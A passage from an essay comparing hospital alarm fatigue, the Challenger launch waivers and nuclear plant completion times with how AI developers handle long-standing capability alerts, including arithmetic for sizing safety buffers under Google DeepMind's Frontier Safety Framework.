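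Premature beats set off the largest group of alarms, 854,901 that month. Doctors once treated frequent premature beats with drugs, and manufacturers built the alarms to find these patients. In 1989 a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped the treatment, but 24 years later the monitors were still producing the alarms. UCSF had made them silent but had some reason to keep them on the screen, since in patients on certain drugs these beats can precede a lethal rhythm.

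When an alarm no longer leads to any action, someone should check whether it still serves a purpose. Most of these alarms at UCSF were probably accurate, but medical opinion about how to respond to them had changed, so nobody needed to prove them false.

### How strong the evidence on fatigue is

When alarms sound too often, staff may stop hearing them. In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American hospital. The patient's monitor had given several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

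Drew and colleagues counted the alarms nurses were exposed to without measuring how nurses responded. The counts make fatigue very plausible, but they cannot show how much more slowly a nurse responds after a hundred false alarms, or how many patients are harmed as a result.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that people generally accept that more alarms probably cause more fatigue, but that evidence for the size of the effect is lacking and researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital about their own fatigue. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more or less fatigue than those who worked fewer.

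That survey is weak evidence against alarm fatigue. It was small, nurses may be poor judges of what they fail to notice, and eight days a month may be enough to get used to the alarms. But it is a reason not to assume that attention declines in proportion to exposure.

Almost all these figures also concern nurses who hear many different alarms, most of them false, from several patients. A developer with one standing alert faces far less noise. If its staff stop paying attention, it will be because the same message keeps appearing and nothing seems to happen as a result.

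### One alarm that repeats

The San Francisco data include a patient much closer to that case. The patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can continue for days or years. The monitor gave 15,296 alarms for the rhythm. It gave another 15,433 for a high heart rate, because the patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute and the hospital's standard limit was 130. Together, the two alarms went off an average of 211 times an hour over a six-day stay.

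Unlike the false alarms, these were for a real condition. A nurse who checked each one would have found the patient in atrial fibrillation but learned nothing new after the first check. The nurse could have changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message and raised the heart rate limit to 150, but left the standard settings in place.

Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors should sound an alarm when atrial fibrillation starts and again when it stops, because a patient may need treatment at the onset and a check for stroke at the end. In between, the monitor would prompt the nurse to choose whether to keep the alarm sounding.

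For the heart rate, they suggested that the monitor should detect repeated alarms and offer the nurse a new limit. If a patient's rate averaged 135, the monitor would display an option to raise the limit to 136 or higher. When treatment brought the rate down to 90, it would display an option to restore the standard limit of 130.

Setting a new alarm limit just above the patient's present condition is a sensible way to handle an alert that is correct but no longer informative, because the alarm sounds again if the patient gets worse. A person has to approve the change, and the monitor later prompts someone to reverse it. An AI developer could similarly set a new alert threshold between the present model's capability and the action threshold, and keep the old alert on the record.

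Unlike an AI indicator, a patient's heart rate can come down again, and its upper limit is easy to choose because doctors have long experience of what a heart can stand. A developer that kept setting a new alert limit just above its latest model's score would get a new alert with each release, and could reach the dangerous level in small steps. The action threshold must therefore stay fixed while the alerts below it move.

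The atrial fibrillation case also provides little evidence about attention. The study does not report how quickly nurses responded to this patient's alarms or whether they missed something else. Hearing 211 alarms an hour is also very different from reading one line in a model card every few months.

### Turning alarms down safely

Hospitals can reduce alarms by silencing those that never lead to treatment. After its study, UCSF silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a mild rhythm disturbance. That alarm had sounded 4,361 times during the month studied, and 94.8% of those alarms were false. Guidelines recommended no treatment even when the alarm was true, and none of the alarms had coincided with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. These are good checks to make before silencing an alarm. But accelerated ventricular rhythm accounted for only about 1% of the month's audible alarms,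 so a nurse on the ward might not have noticed the difference.

Boston Medical Center drew the opposite conclusion about the same alarm. Drew and colleagues describe an improvement project there, by Whalen and colleagues, that put accelerated ventricular rhythm at the highest crisis level to "ensure that nursing staff viewed these alarms as they occurred". Drew's group in San Francisco could not see why staff should put up with a loud alarm for a harmless event. Their objection seems right for this rhythm, but both hospitals were trying to get rid of the middle category, audible alarms that everyone feels free to ignore.

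Another possible remedy is to delay the alarm briefly. One analysis of old recordings found that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could remove 70% of low-oxygen alarms, but it had no data on how the delay would affect patients. UCSF was running a randomised trial to find out whether a 20-second delay, combined with an alarm limit of 88% instead of 90%, was safe.

More recent data suggest that delays could remove many alarms elsewhere too. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, published in March 2026, counted 565,413 pulse oximeter alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers inferred that many were unwarranted. That is likely for the many that lasted only two seconds, but an alarm can also be short because a nurse quickly helped the baby.

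Delaying an alarm by a few seconds doesn't help with a standing alert, which has already lasted longer than that. Telling staff to pay more attention doesn't help much either. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual. The share of effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with the cause or told a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half of the alarms.

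## What happens by default: the Challenger launch waivers and nuclear plant time limits

When a nurse silences an alarm and does nothing else, the patient's treatment continues by default. NASA's space shuttle programme worked much the same way in 1985, when a manager formally blocked launches because of damaged seals and then waived the block for six flights in a row. At an American nuclear plant, the default is to stop. If a backup generator fails and the operators can't fix it within the time limit, they have to shut the reactor down.

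### Seals that should never have burned

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring held in the burning gas, a secondary O-ring served as its backup, and putty shielded both from the heat. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

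Gas reached a ring on the shuttle's second flight. The table shows the main steps after that.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | How managers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory |
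| January 1985 | Gas had passed the primary ring in four joints, and for the first time heat had affected a secondary ring | Called the risk acceptable, partly because of the backup ring |
| April 1985 | One primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring behind it had lost 0.032 | Blamed a weak leak check and raised its pressure |

Tests in 1977 had shown that the metal joint opened slightly at ignition, which could leave the secondary ring, the joint's backup, unable to seal. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project, accepted this in 1982 and reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. The shuttle flew 20 more times, and managers continued to cite the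 secondary ring as a reason not to worry.

The safety margin in the 1984 calculation was about 5%, and the April 1985 damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. According to Marshall, the calculation assumed that the primary ring had sealed, but in April it never did. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty alone could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, but at 200 pounds the air would always blow through the putty and reveal one.

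But holes in the putty also let hot gas reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, near the bottom of the boosters, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% when NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds to 100, and to 88% at 200. Raising the pressure may still have been sensible, since a slightly eroded ring that seals is better than one that doesn't. But it meant that NASA expected some damage on nearly every flight, which made it much harder to notice if the damage began to signal a different problem.

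### A constraint and six waivers

Inspectors found the April damage in late June 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a *launch constraint*. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint was supposed to stop launches by default until engineers had fixed the problem or had good enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and did so for every flight from July 1985 to January 1986. Five of the six shuttles came back with new signs of hot gas at the seals, though none had damage to a secondary ring. Mulloy testified that a constraint meant presenting the data at the next flight's readiness review and checking that the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". Each damaged ring that didn't cause a disaster became part of that experience base, which loosened the standard for the next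 flight.

NASA reviewed each launch in stages, from the contractors to the project managers at Marshall, then the programme manager in Houston, and finally headquarters. Its rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Houston, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any of the briefing documents. The officials in Houston and at headquarters responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the six waivers.

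When Mulloy was asked whom he had told about the O-ring problem, he answered, "Everyone, sir." That was partly true. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed history of the seal damage and said flying was safe while they worked on a fix. Headquarters knew the seals were eroding, but apparently didn't know that anyone had formally blocked launches because of it. The Rogers Commission thought the August briefing alone was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

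The constraint was also on the wrong joint. It came from damage to a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, one of those connecting the booster segments, and Marshall's file on the field joints had no such constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his company in July 1985 that the failure seen in the nozzle joint could kill the crew if it happened in a field joint.

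The record of the constraint disappeared too. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, particularly those open for six months or more. Thiokol then asked NASA to close the seal problem and gave 17 reasons, some of which were tests it still planned to do. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he would close an unsolved problem, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

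Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had refused Thiokol's request, but that staff had mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said this was why the constraint didn't come up in Challenger's readiness review. The dates don't quite fit his explanation, because the main review was on 15 January, before the problem was marked closed, although Marshall's file had noted the request in December. Challenger took off on 28 January with no waiver on record and broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

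### What a safe return proves

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". The shuttle flies with damaged seals, nothing happens, and people conclude that the risk is lower than they thought.

Twenty-four safe flights are only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)^24, or about 38%. NASA's record was therefore consistent with a risk that nobody would have accepted openly.

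The flights also differed in temperature. The coldest launch before Challenger's had a joint temperature of 53°F, and Challenger's was 31°F. Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In a Thiokol bench test at 100°F, an O-ring kept contact as the metal moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

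On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with seal damage and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one, because field joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F, but its management reversed the advice over its engineers' objections. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at Marshall, decided not to refer the matter to Houston. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The engineers who wanted to stop had to make a convincing argument about a temperature at which no shuttle had flown, against people who could point to 24 successful flights.

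A standing alert on an AI model can lead to the same mistake. Google made a fresh judgment each time it found that a model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. But a company could easily start to treat a string of such findings as evidence that the next model will be fine too.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how this happened, which she called the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers and managers saw damage that their design did not allow for, studied it, and found a technical reason to accept it. That damage then became the new normal, so they could accept the next problem if it was only a little worse.

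In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives to keep to a schedule. Schedule and budget pressure had shaped what seemed reasonable to everyone. The work was divided among so many specialists and levels of management that few people saw the whole record. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have helped much, because their successors would have learned the same habits.

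A serious objection is that several of the people who knew the seals best never came to see the damage as normal. In 1979, Marshall engineers wrote a memo calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and the Rogers Commission could find no reply to it. In October 1985, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol began a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" A shared culture doesn't explain very well why the warnings came from engineers and stopped with particular managers. The failure to report the constraint to Houston also doesn't look like following the rules.

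The Commission put more of the blame on those managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it found that the danger of the joints was either known to managers at both Marshall and Thiokol or ought to have been, and that they neither acted promptly nor told senior officials.

But some of the critics' best witnesses also support Vaughan. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, meaning those within the existing data. Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Both explanations seem partly true. Which is truer may not matter much for designing a rule about alerts, because a deadline that stops operations by default would restrain both a reckless manager and one who has got used to the damage.

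### A failed diesel generator, hour by hour

A nuclear reactor needs electricity for its safety systems even after it shuts down. That power normally comes from the grid, with emergency diesel generators as backup. If a plant has two generators and loses one, it has only one backup generator left.

Every American reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, which list the minimum equipment the plant needs to run safely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, if a plant doesn't meet one of these requirements, its operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action the specifications permit. The time allowed for each action is its *completion time*.

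The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, publishes standard specifications for each main type of reactor. Suppose that one generator in a plant with a Westinghouse reactor fails at 08:00 on a Monday. The standard deadlines, which individual plants may vary, are these:

| Deadline | What the operators must do |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, then every 8 hours | Check that the plant's connections to the grid are working |
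| Tuesday 08:00 | Establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or start it as a test |
| Thursday 08:00 | Return the failed generator to service |
| Thursday 14:00, if they have not | Stop the chain reaction (*hot standby*) |
| Thursday 20:00, if they still have not | Cool the reactor below about 350°F (*hot shutdown*) |

If the second generator also fails, the operators have two hours to get one of them working. If they repair the generator after the shutdown has begun, they can stop the shutdown.

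The time limit starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the equipment is out of service. After that, the shutdown doesn't require a decision by the company or an order from the NRC. A manager who wants to keep the reactor running past the deadline has to get permission first.

The NRC says the specifications are meant to keep a plant safe even if any single component fails, which is why safety systems have duplicates. The completion time is the short period a plant may run without one of those duplicates, and the standard limit for a generator is three days. NASA flew the shuttle for more than three years after formally recognising that its booster joint had no reliable backup.

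The NRC also anticipated that operators might keep renewing the allowance. If a second part fails while the first is still broken, the time limit normally still runs from the first failure, with at most 24 extra hours to fix the second. The NRC points out that some combinations of faults would let a plant alternate between them and run indefinitely without meeting the original condition, so plants must have controls that limit the total time. The US terrorism bulletins, which successive officials renewed, had no such limit.

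### How a plant gets more time

Some plants have permission to calculate longer completion times from the risk. The basic idea is to work out how much the missing equipment raises the chance of damage to the reactor core, and then how long the plant can run before the extra risk adds up to a set limit:

allowed days = 365 × risk limit ÷ (yearly risk with the equipment out − normal yearly risk)

Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in a million, and losing a generator raises the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The plant could then run for about 18 days. If something else broke and the yearly chance rose to 11 in 100,000, the allowed time would fall to less than four days.

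Under the NRC's standard text, plants must recalculate the time limit whenever their condition changes. If the change is unexpected, they have at most 12 hours to do so. If the new limit is shorter than the time that has already passed, the shutdown clock starts immediately. Whatever the result of the calculation, the limit can never exceed 30 days.

A plant can also ask the NRC for a one-time extension. On 15 December 2016, a connecting rod and a piston broke in a diesel generator during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The plant's licence allowed ten days to fix it, more than the standard three, but the NRC noted that the repair would take longer and the plant would then have to shut down. The owner applied for 21 days, and the NRC agreed two days before the deadline.

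Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, listed what the owner had to do in return. The owner brought in three portable generators, had a spare pump ready to supply cooling water, and promised to put off optional maintenance on the remaining generator and the power lines. The NRC staff would judge any further request on its own merits. The owner soon made another request, this time based on a risk calculation, and got 62 days. The NRC later explained that the owner had found the cause of the failure, that the other generators did not share it, and that the calculation met its criteria.

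Troy Pruett, the NRC manager who oversaw the inspectors at Palo Verde, filed formal objections to both extensions. A review panel upheld the approvals, though not unanimously, and made 18 observations about how the staff had reached them. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, went through them for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC. Several are uncomfortable:

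- NRC guidance told staff not to consider requests for more than 14 days with a generator out.
- The NRC had refused a similar request for 65 days from another plant in 2015, and the panel could find no discernible difference between the cases.
- The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service during the 62 days.
- The first approval had no condition requiring a shutdown if the remaining generator turned out to have the same fault. The second did.

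The panel found so much wrong and still sided with the staff, which Lochbaum could not understand. The panel could consistently do both because a decision can be acceptable even if the reasons on file are poor. But the case shows that a strict default can also be loosened over time. The limit at this plant had grown from the standard three days to ten, then 21, then 62. In 2019 the NRC let Palo Verde adopt calculated completion times, according to its *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2019).

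Still, the owner had to make a written case each time to people outside the company, offer extra protection, and accept a new end date. Pruett's objections got a formal review and a published answer. At Marshall, the same man imposed the constraint and waived it, and he did not have to offer anything in exchange.

### The cost of stopping

Shutting down is not always the safe choice. In 1982, a reactor at the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its high-pressure emergency cooling pumps. Regional NRC staff worried that the specifications could force a plant in that position to shut down fast, making it more likely to need the equipment that had failed.

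NRC's *Issue 59* describes an attempt to quantify this for a different type of reactor with two emergency cooling systems out of action. The analysts estimated a 0.25% chance that the shutdown itself would interrupt the reactor's normal water supply. If the plant kept running, they expected about 0.58 such interruptions a year, or a 0.16% chance each day. On these figures, keeping the plant running is safer only if the repair takes less than about 1.6 days.

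The NRC stressed that the result depended heavily on the assumptions, so nobody should use it to set a time limit. But the underlying argument is useful. Shutting down carries a one-time risk, while the risk of running with broken equipment grows every day. The case for continuing therefore weakens the longer the equipment stays broken, whereas at NASA each extra flight seemed to strengthen it.

After the regional staff raised their concern, the NRC published a rule that lets operators depart from their specifications in an emergency. The agency decided against detailed guidance on when they may do so because it wanted to leave room for situations nobody could anticipate.

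Needless shutdowns are also expensive. The analysis put the cost of a lost day at $300,000, at the prices of the time, so a plant has a reason to conclude that its equipment is fit. The clock starts only when an operator determines that something is out of service, so it doesn't start if everyone agrees to call a doubtful generator working. The NRC limits this temptation with tests that have a pass mark. In one of them, a generator must typically reach the right voltage and frequency within ten seconds of starting. Without such a test, people who want an old item off the list can remove it with a letter, as Thiokol's request to close the seal problem shows.

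Continuing by default has a drawback that is easier to overlook, because usually nothing goes wrong. Grounding the shuttles in 1985 would have been a much bigger step than shutting down a reactor for a few days, and NASA avoided it. One Thiokol engineer estimated that some of the lasting repairs to the joint would take several years. After the accident NASA had to stop flying anyway, and the shuttle did not fly again until September 1988.

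Completion times work best for faults that someone can repair, like a broken piston. An AI developer usually can't repair a capability, so a clock that ran until the alert cleared might never stop. The clock could instead run until the developer finishes a specific task, such as bringing its safeguards up to a stated standard or replacing a test that is no longer useful.

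## What a long alert shows about the distance between thresholds

If a developer needs five months to build safeguards, its alert has to trip at least five months before a model becomes dangerous. A wider safety buffer gives the developer more time but also keeps the alert on longer. A standing alert can therefore be a sign of careful planning. The developer can roughly estimate how long it should last with simple arithmetic.

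### How large the buffer has to be

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *B* is the safety buffer, in points on some scale of capability
- *r* is the rate of progress, in points a month
- *T* is the test interval, in months
- *L* is the lead time, the number of months the developer needs to prepare safeguards.

In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold and capability passes it the next day. The developer doesn't find out until the next test, when capability has risen by almost *r* × *T*. It rises by another *r* × *L* while the developer prepares the safeguards. The buffer has to be large enough for both:

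*B* ≥ *r*(*T* + *L*)

For this purpose, *r* should be the fastest progress that the developer thinks plausible. How long the alert stays on depends on the progress that actually happens:

time under alert = *B* ÷ actual *r*

Tests detect the start and the end of this period late, so the observed time can be wrong by up to one test interval in either direction.

On the hypothetical scale from earlier, the alert is at 60 and the CCL is at 80. In this invented example, the developer tests every 3 months, needs 5 months to prepare safeguards, and thinks models could gain at most 2.5 points a month. The buffer must be at least 2.5 × (3 + 5) = 20 points, so an alert at 60 is just low enough.

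| Actual progress | Time under alert | When the safeguards are ready, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points a month | 16 months | 8 months early |
| 2.5 points a month | 8 months | Just in time |
| 5 points a month | 4 months | 4 months late |

At 1.25 points a month, the alert stays on for 16 months even though nobody has made a mistake. The developer prepared for progress twice that fast, so the alert lasts twice as long as the developer's planned minimum.

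Now suppose that a new training method adds 12 points at once. The developer's best model scored 58 at the last test, so its successor would score 70. If progress then continues at 2.5 points a month, the next test gives a score of 77.5. Capability reaches the CCL a month later, four months before the safeguards are ready. An extra test right after the jump would reduce that delay to one month.

To guard against such a jump, the developer would have to add 12 points to the buffer and set the alert at 48. The larger buffer would make the alert last longer if the jump never came. At 1.25 points of progress a month, it would stay on for almost 26 months.

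Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines an alert threshold as one designed to flag when a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Read literally, this definition covers the test interval but not the lead time. In the example, it would require a buffer of only 7.5 points, with the alert at 72.5. A model could then score 72 at one test and be almost at the CCL by the next, before anyone had started on the safeguards. The difference between these two ways of calculating the buffer might explain why Google has described the buffer's size inconsistently.

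Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) dealt with the lead time in another way. If a model tripped the alert before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests. Pausing development reduces *r* to zero for that company, so it can make up for a buffer that is too small. But a pause burdens the company far more than an early alert does, and a company with a product to release will be reluctant to use it.

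### If progress is not smooth

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain the continuity assumption behind Google's buffer. They assume that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume that capabilities rise smoothly over calendar time, because if AI begins to automate AI research, those inputs could grow much faster and several years of progress could happen in one.

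Google's first framework fitted this assumption well. Google aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have doubled the effect of that computing power every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute about elevenfold a year, or sixfold in about nine months. At those rates, the fine-tuning rule would usually have required a test first. If inputs grew much faster, the compute rule would automatically have required tests sooner.

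The lead time doesn't automatically shrink when progress speeds up. If progress in the example became three times as fast and the developer tested three times as often, the part of the buffer that covers the test interval would stay at 7.5 points, but the part that covers the five months of preparation would grow from 12.5 points to 37.5. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the safety work by then, which would shorten the lead time too. They may be right, but AI would have to speed up safety work, including the parts that involve outside experts and regulators, about as much as it speeds up everything else.

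Google later stopped publishing the figures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says only that the company intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentions a "fixed cadence" without stating the interval. During the cyber alert, Google published a relevant model card every 75 days on average, which is the best public estimate of *T*.

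The evidence for smooth progress is good when scores are averaged over many tasks. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted average scores on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model it was predicting. Another extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by as much as 20 points. If the example's scale ran from 0 to 100, a 20-point error would use up the whole buffer.

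Individual tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance went from guessing to more than 90% correct from one model to the next. In both of their examples, the later model used about ten times as much computing power as the earlier one, so a developer that tested at every sixfold increase would have run a test in between.

They can tolerate a sudden improvement if it meets three conditions. It must not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. It must be rare enough for the company to afford an emergency response. It must also be narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses still prevent serious harm. Less predictable progress requires wider margins, and they accept that adequate protection would at some point become too expensive.

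These conditions hold somewhat less well for cyberattacks, because small improvements in many skills can combine to raise the success rate of whole attacks suddenly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each phase. If an attack has seven phases and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time, it completes the attack about 8% of the time. At 90% per phase it completes 48% of attacks, and at 97% it completes 81%. An alert based on separate skills would show steady progress while the success rate for whole attacks rose tenfold. Something like this may explain how Argon solved all 12 of Google's attack scenarios when the previous generation had solved 5.

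A jump can also come from outside the company. Shah and colleagues worry that someone could greatly improve models already in public use by discovering a new way to prompt or equip them. Users would then have a capability that no safety test had covered, and testing new models more often would not prevent this.

### What Google's scores can and cannot settle

Under the formula for the time under alert, an alert that lasts much longer than the test interval plus the lead time suggests that the developer set a cautious buffer or that progress was slower than it feared. If its models already score near the test's maximum, the developer may also be unable to tell where in the buffer they are.

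Slow progress is the hardest of these explanations to defend in Google's case. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 1 of the 12 hard challenges. Google DeepMind later reported 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat, because Flash models are Google's cheaper line and Gemini 3 Pro had better tools. Progress also stalled in the summer of 2025, when Deep Think solved no more hard challenges than its predecessor. But a stall of a few months cannot explain a 17-month alert.

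In May 2025 Google thought a model might reach the CCL within months, but it took well over a year. Either progress was slower than Google had feared, or the CCL was further away than the company thought. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because either would make the alert last longer.

By November 2025, the older test could no longer measure improvement. This explains why outsiders couldn't track the models' progress through the buffer, but not why the alert lasted so long, because by then Google based its verdict on harder challenges that Gemini 3 Pro could not solve.

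So a fairly wide buffer is the most likely explanation, but nobody outside Google can say how wide. The company has not published the alert's threshold, and its two sets of challenges have no common scale. The tests also count solved challenges rather than measure expected harm, which is how the CCL is defined.

Google also redefined the CCL twice in 2025. In 2024, it was one of two cyber CCLs and described a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. If the second change, in September, made the level harder to reach, the buffer widened while the alert was on.

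The end of the alert is uncertain too. Google DeepMind allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models when deciding whether a model may have reached a CCL. An alert therefore ends with a "cannot rule out" verdict somewhat before the best estimate of the model's capability reaches the CCL. Argon may be a little below the CCL or far above it.

Other companies' levels are a poor guide to the distance between thresholds. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity describes roughly the same harm as Google's CCL. Yet in February 2026, OpenAI began treating a model as High while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its CCL. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its upcoming model Astra. Two months later, Google could not rule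 out its CCL for Argon, which Artificial Analysis rated on par with GPT-6 Astra on general capability.

The models may differ more in hacking ability than in general ability, but the companies may also be setting their thresholds a whole level apart. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to the amount of harm it defines as severe, which makes the levels hard to compare.

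Anterola and colleagues would put both companies' levels on one scale of expected yearly harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They also adjust for who can use the model, since a model limited to vetted users adds less harm than one open to everyone. A safety buffer could then be stated as a sum of money.

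For now the sum would be very rough. They use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe many of their other figures as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological risks.

A simpler improvement would be to publish a score that can rise gradually, together with the value that trips the alert. Google DeepMind publishes such a score for machine learning research. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on a set of research tasks, relative to a human solution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 three months later. Readers can see roughly how fast the score is rising, but they cannot estimate when it will trip the alert because the card doesn't give the alert value.

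### Five ways to reset an alert

A developer can respond to a long alert by changing a threshold, the test, the schedule or the safeguards. Each keeps something useful but can hide something else.

| Change | What it keeps | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert threshold | A new alert will again be news | How much of the buffer models have already used |
| Add a level in between | The old alert and the action threshold | Uncertainty about where the new level really lies |
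| Replace the test | The ability to measure further progress | The rate of progress, if old and new scores are not comparable |
| Shorten the test interval | Both thresholds and the old scores | The lack of safeguards, if frequent tests look like enough of a response |
| Act as if models had reached the action threshold | Protection that doesn't depend on a precise test | Whether capability has reached that threshold, and how far it has gone beyond |

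Raising the alert threshold is the riskiest of these, though the formula allows it in one case. If the developer in the example has been building safeguards during the alert and now needs only one more month to deploy them, the necessary buffer falls from 20 points to 10. The developer could then move the alert threshold from 60 to 70 and still have time to act. Hospitals accept a similar exception when a blood test justifies the second oxygen scale. A measured change in one of the formula's inputs can justify raising a threshold, but the length of the alert can't.

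Google's rules have become more permissive about models that trip an alert but remain quite distant from the critical capability level (CCL). The February 2025 framework suggested additional ways of assessing capability. By April 2026, the framework suggested updating the alert threshold, provided the risk was acceptable. The older approach seems better for a long alert, because extra tests can show whether the CCL really is distant.

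An intermediate level keeps the old results comparable and shows when something has changed, but it needs a clear definition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, points out that the only difference between Google's tracked and critical levels for biological and similar weapons is that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. The framework doesn't explain how these differ in practice, so nobody can say how much warning the lower level gives.

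The test needs replacing once models score nearly full marks, but the new test may not last. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built. A developer that orders a new test only after the old one has become too easy may find that the new one is too easy as well.

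Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of typical attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. When statisticians change the basket, they price the old and new baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. A developer can similarly change tests without losing the trend by running a few older models on the new test. Rodriguez and colleagues also wanted to measure how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, which could show progress between one solved challenge and the next.

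Testing more often reduces the buffer a developer needs, but only up to a point. If the developer in the example tested every month instead of every three, it would need a buffer of 15 points instead of 20. Even with constant testing, it would need 12.5 points, because the safeguards would still take five months. Running a worn-out test more often only adds cost.

Acting as if models had reached the action threshold works best when no available test can settle the question. OpenAI did this with Astra, at least in its public announcement, a day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Lead time no longer matters once the threshold's safeguards are in place. But strict safeguards hinder legitimate users, including network defenders. The developer also has to start measuring the distance to the next dangerous level, if it has defined one. Google had not defined one for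 cyber in its April 2026 framework.

In November 2025, Google's most informative option would probably have been to use the new test, run a few older models on it, and add a level between the alert and the CCL.

### How far apart to place new levels

A new level should be far enough from the last one that ordinary progress doesn't skip it, but near enough that it doesn't stay tripped for a year without telling anyone anything. A reasonable rule is to expect each level to last one or two test intervals:

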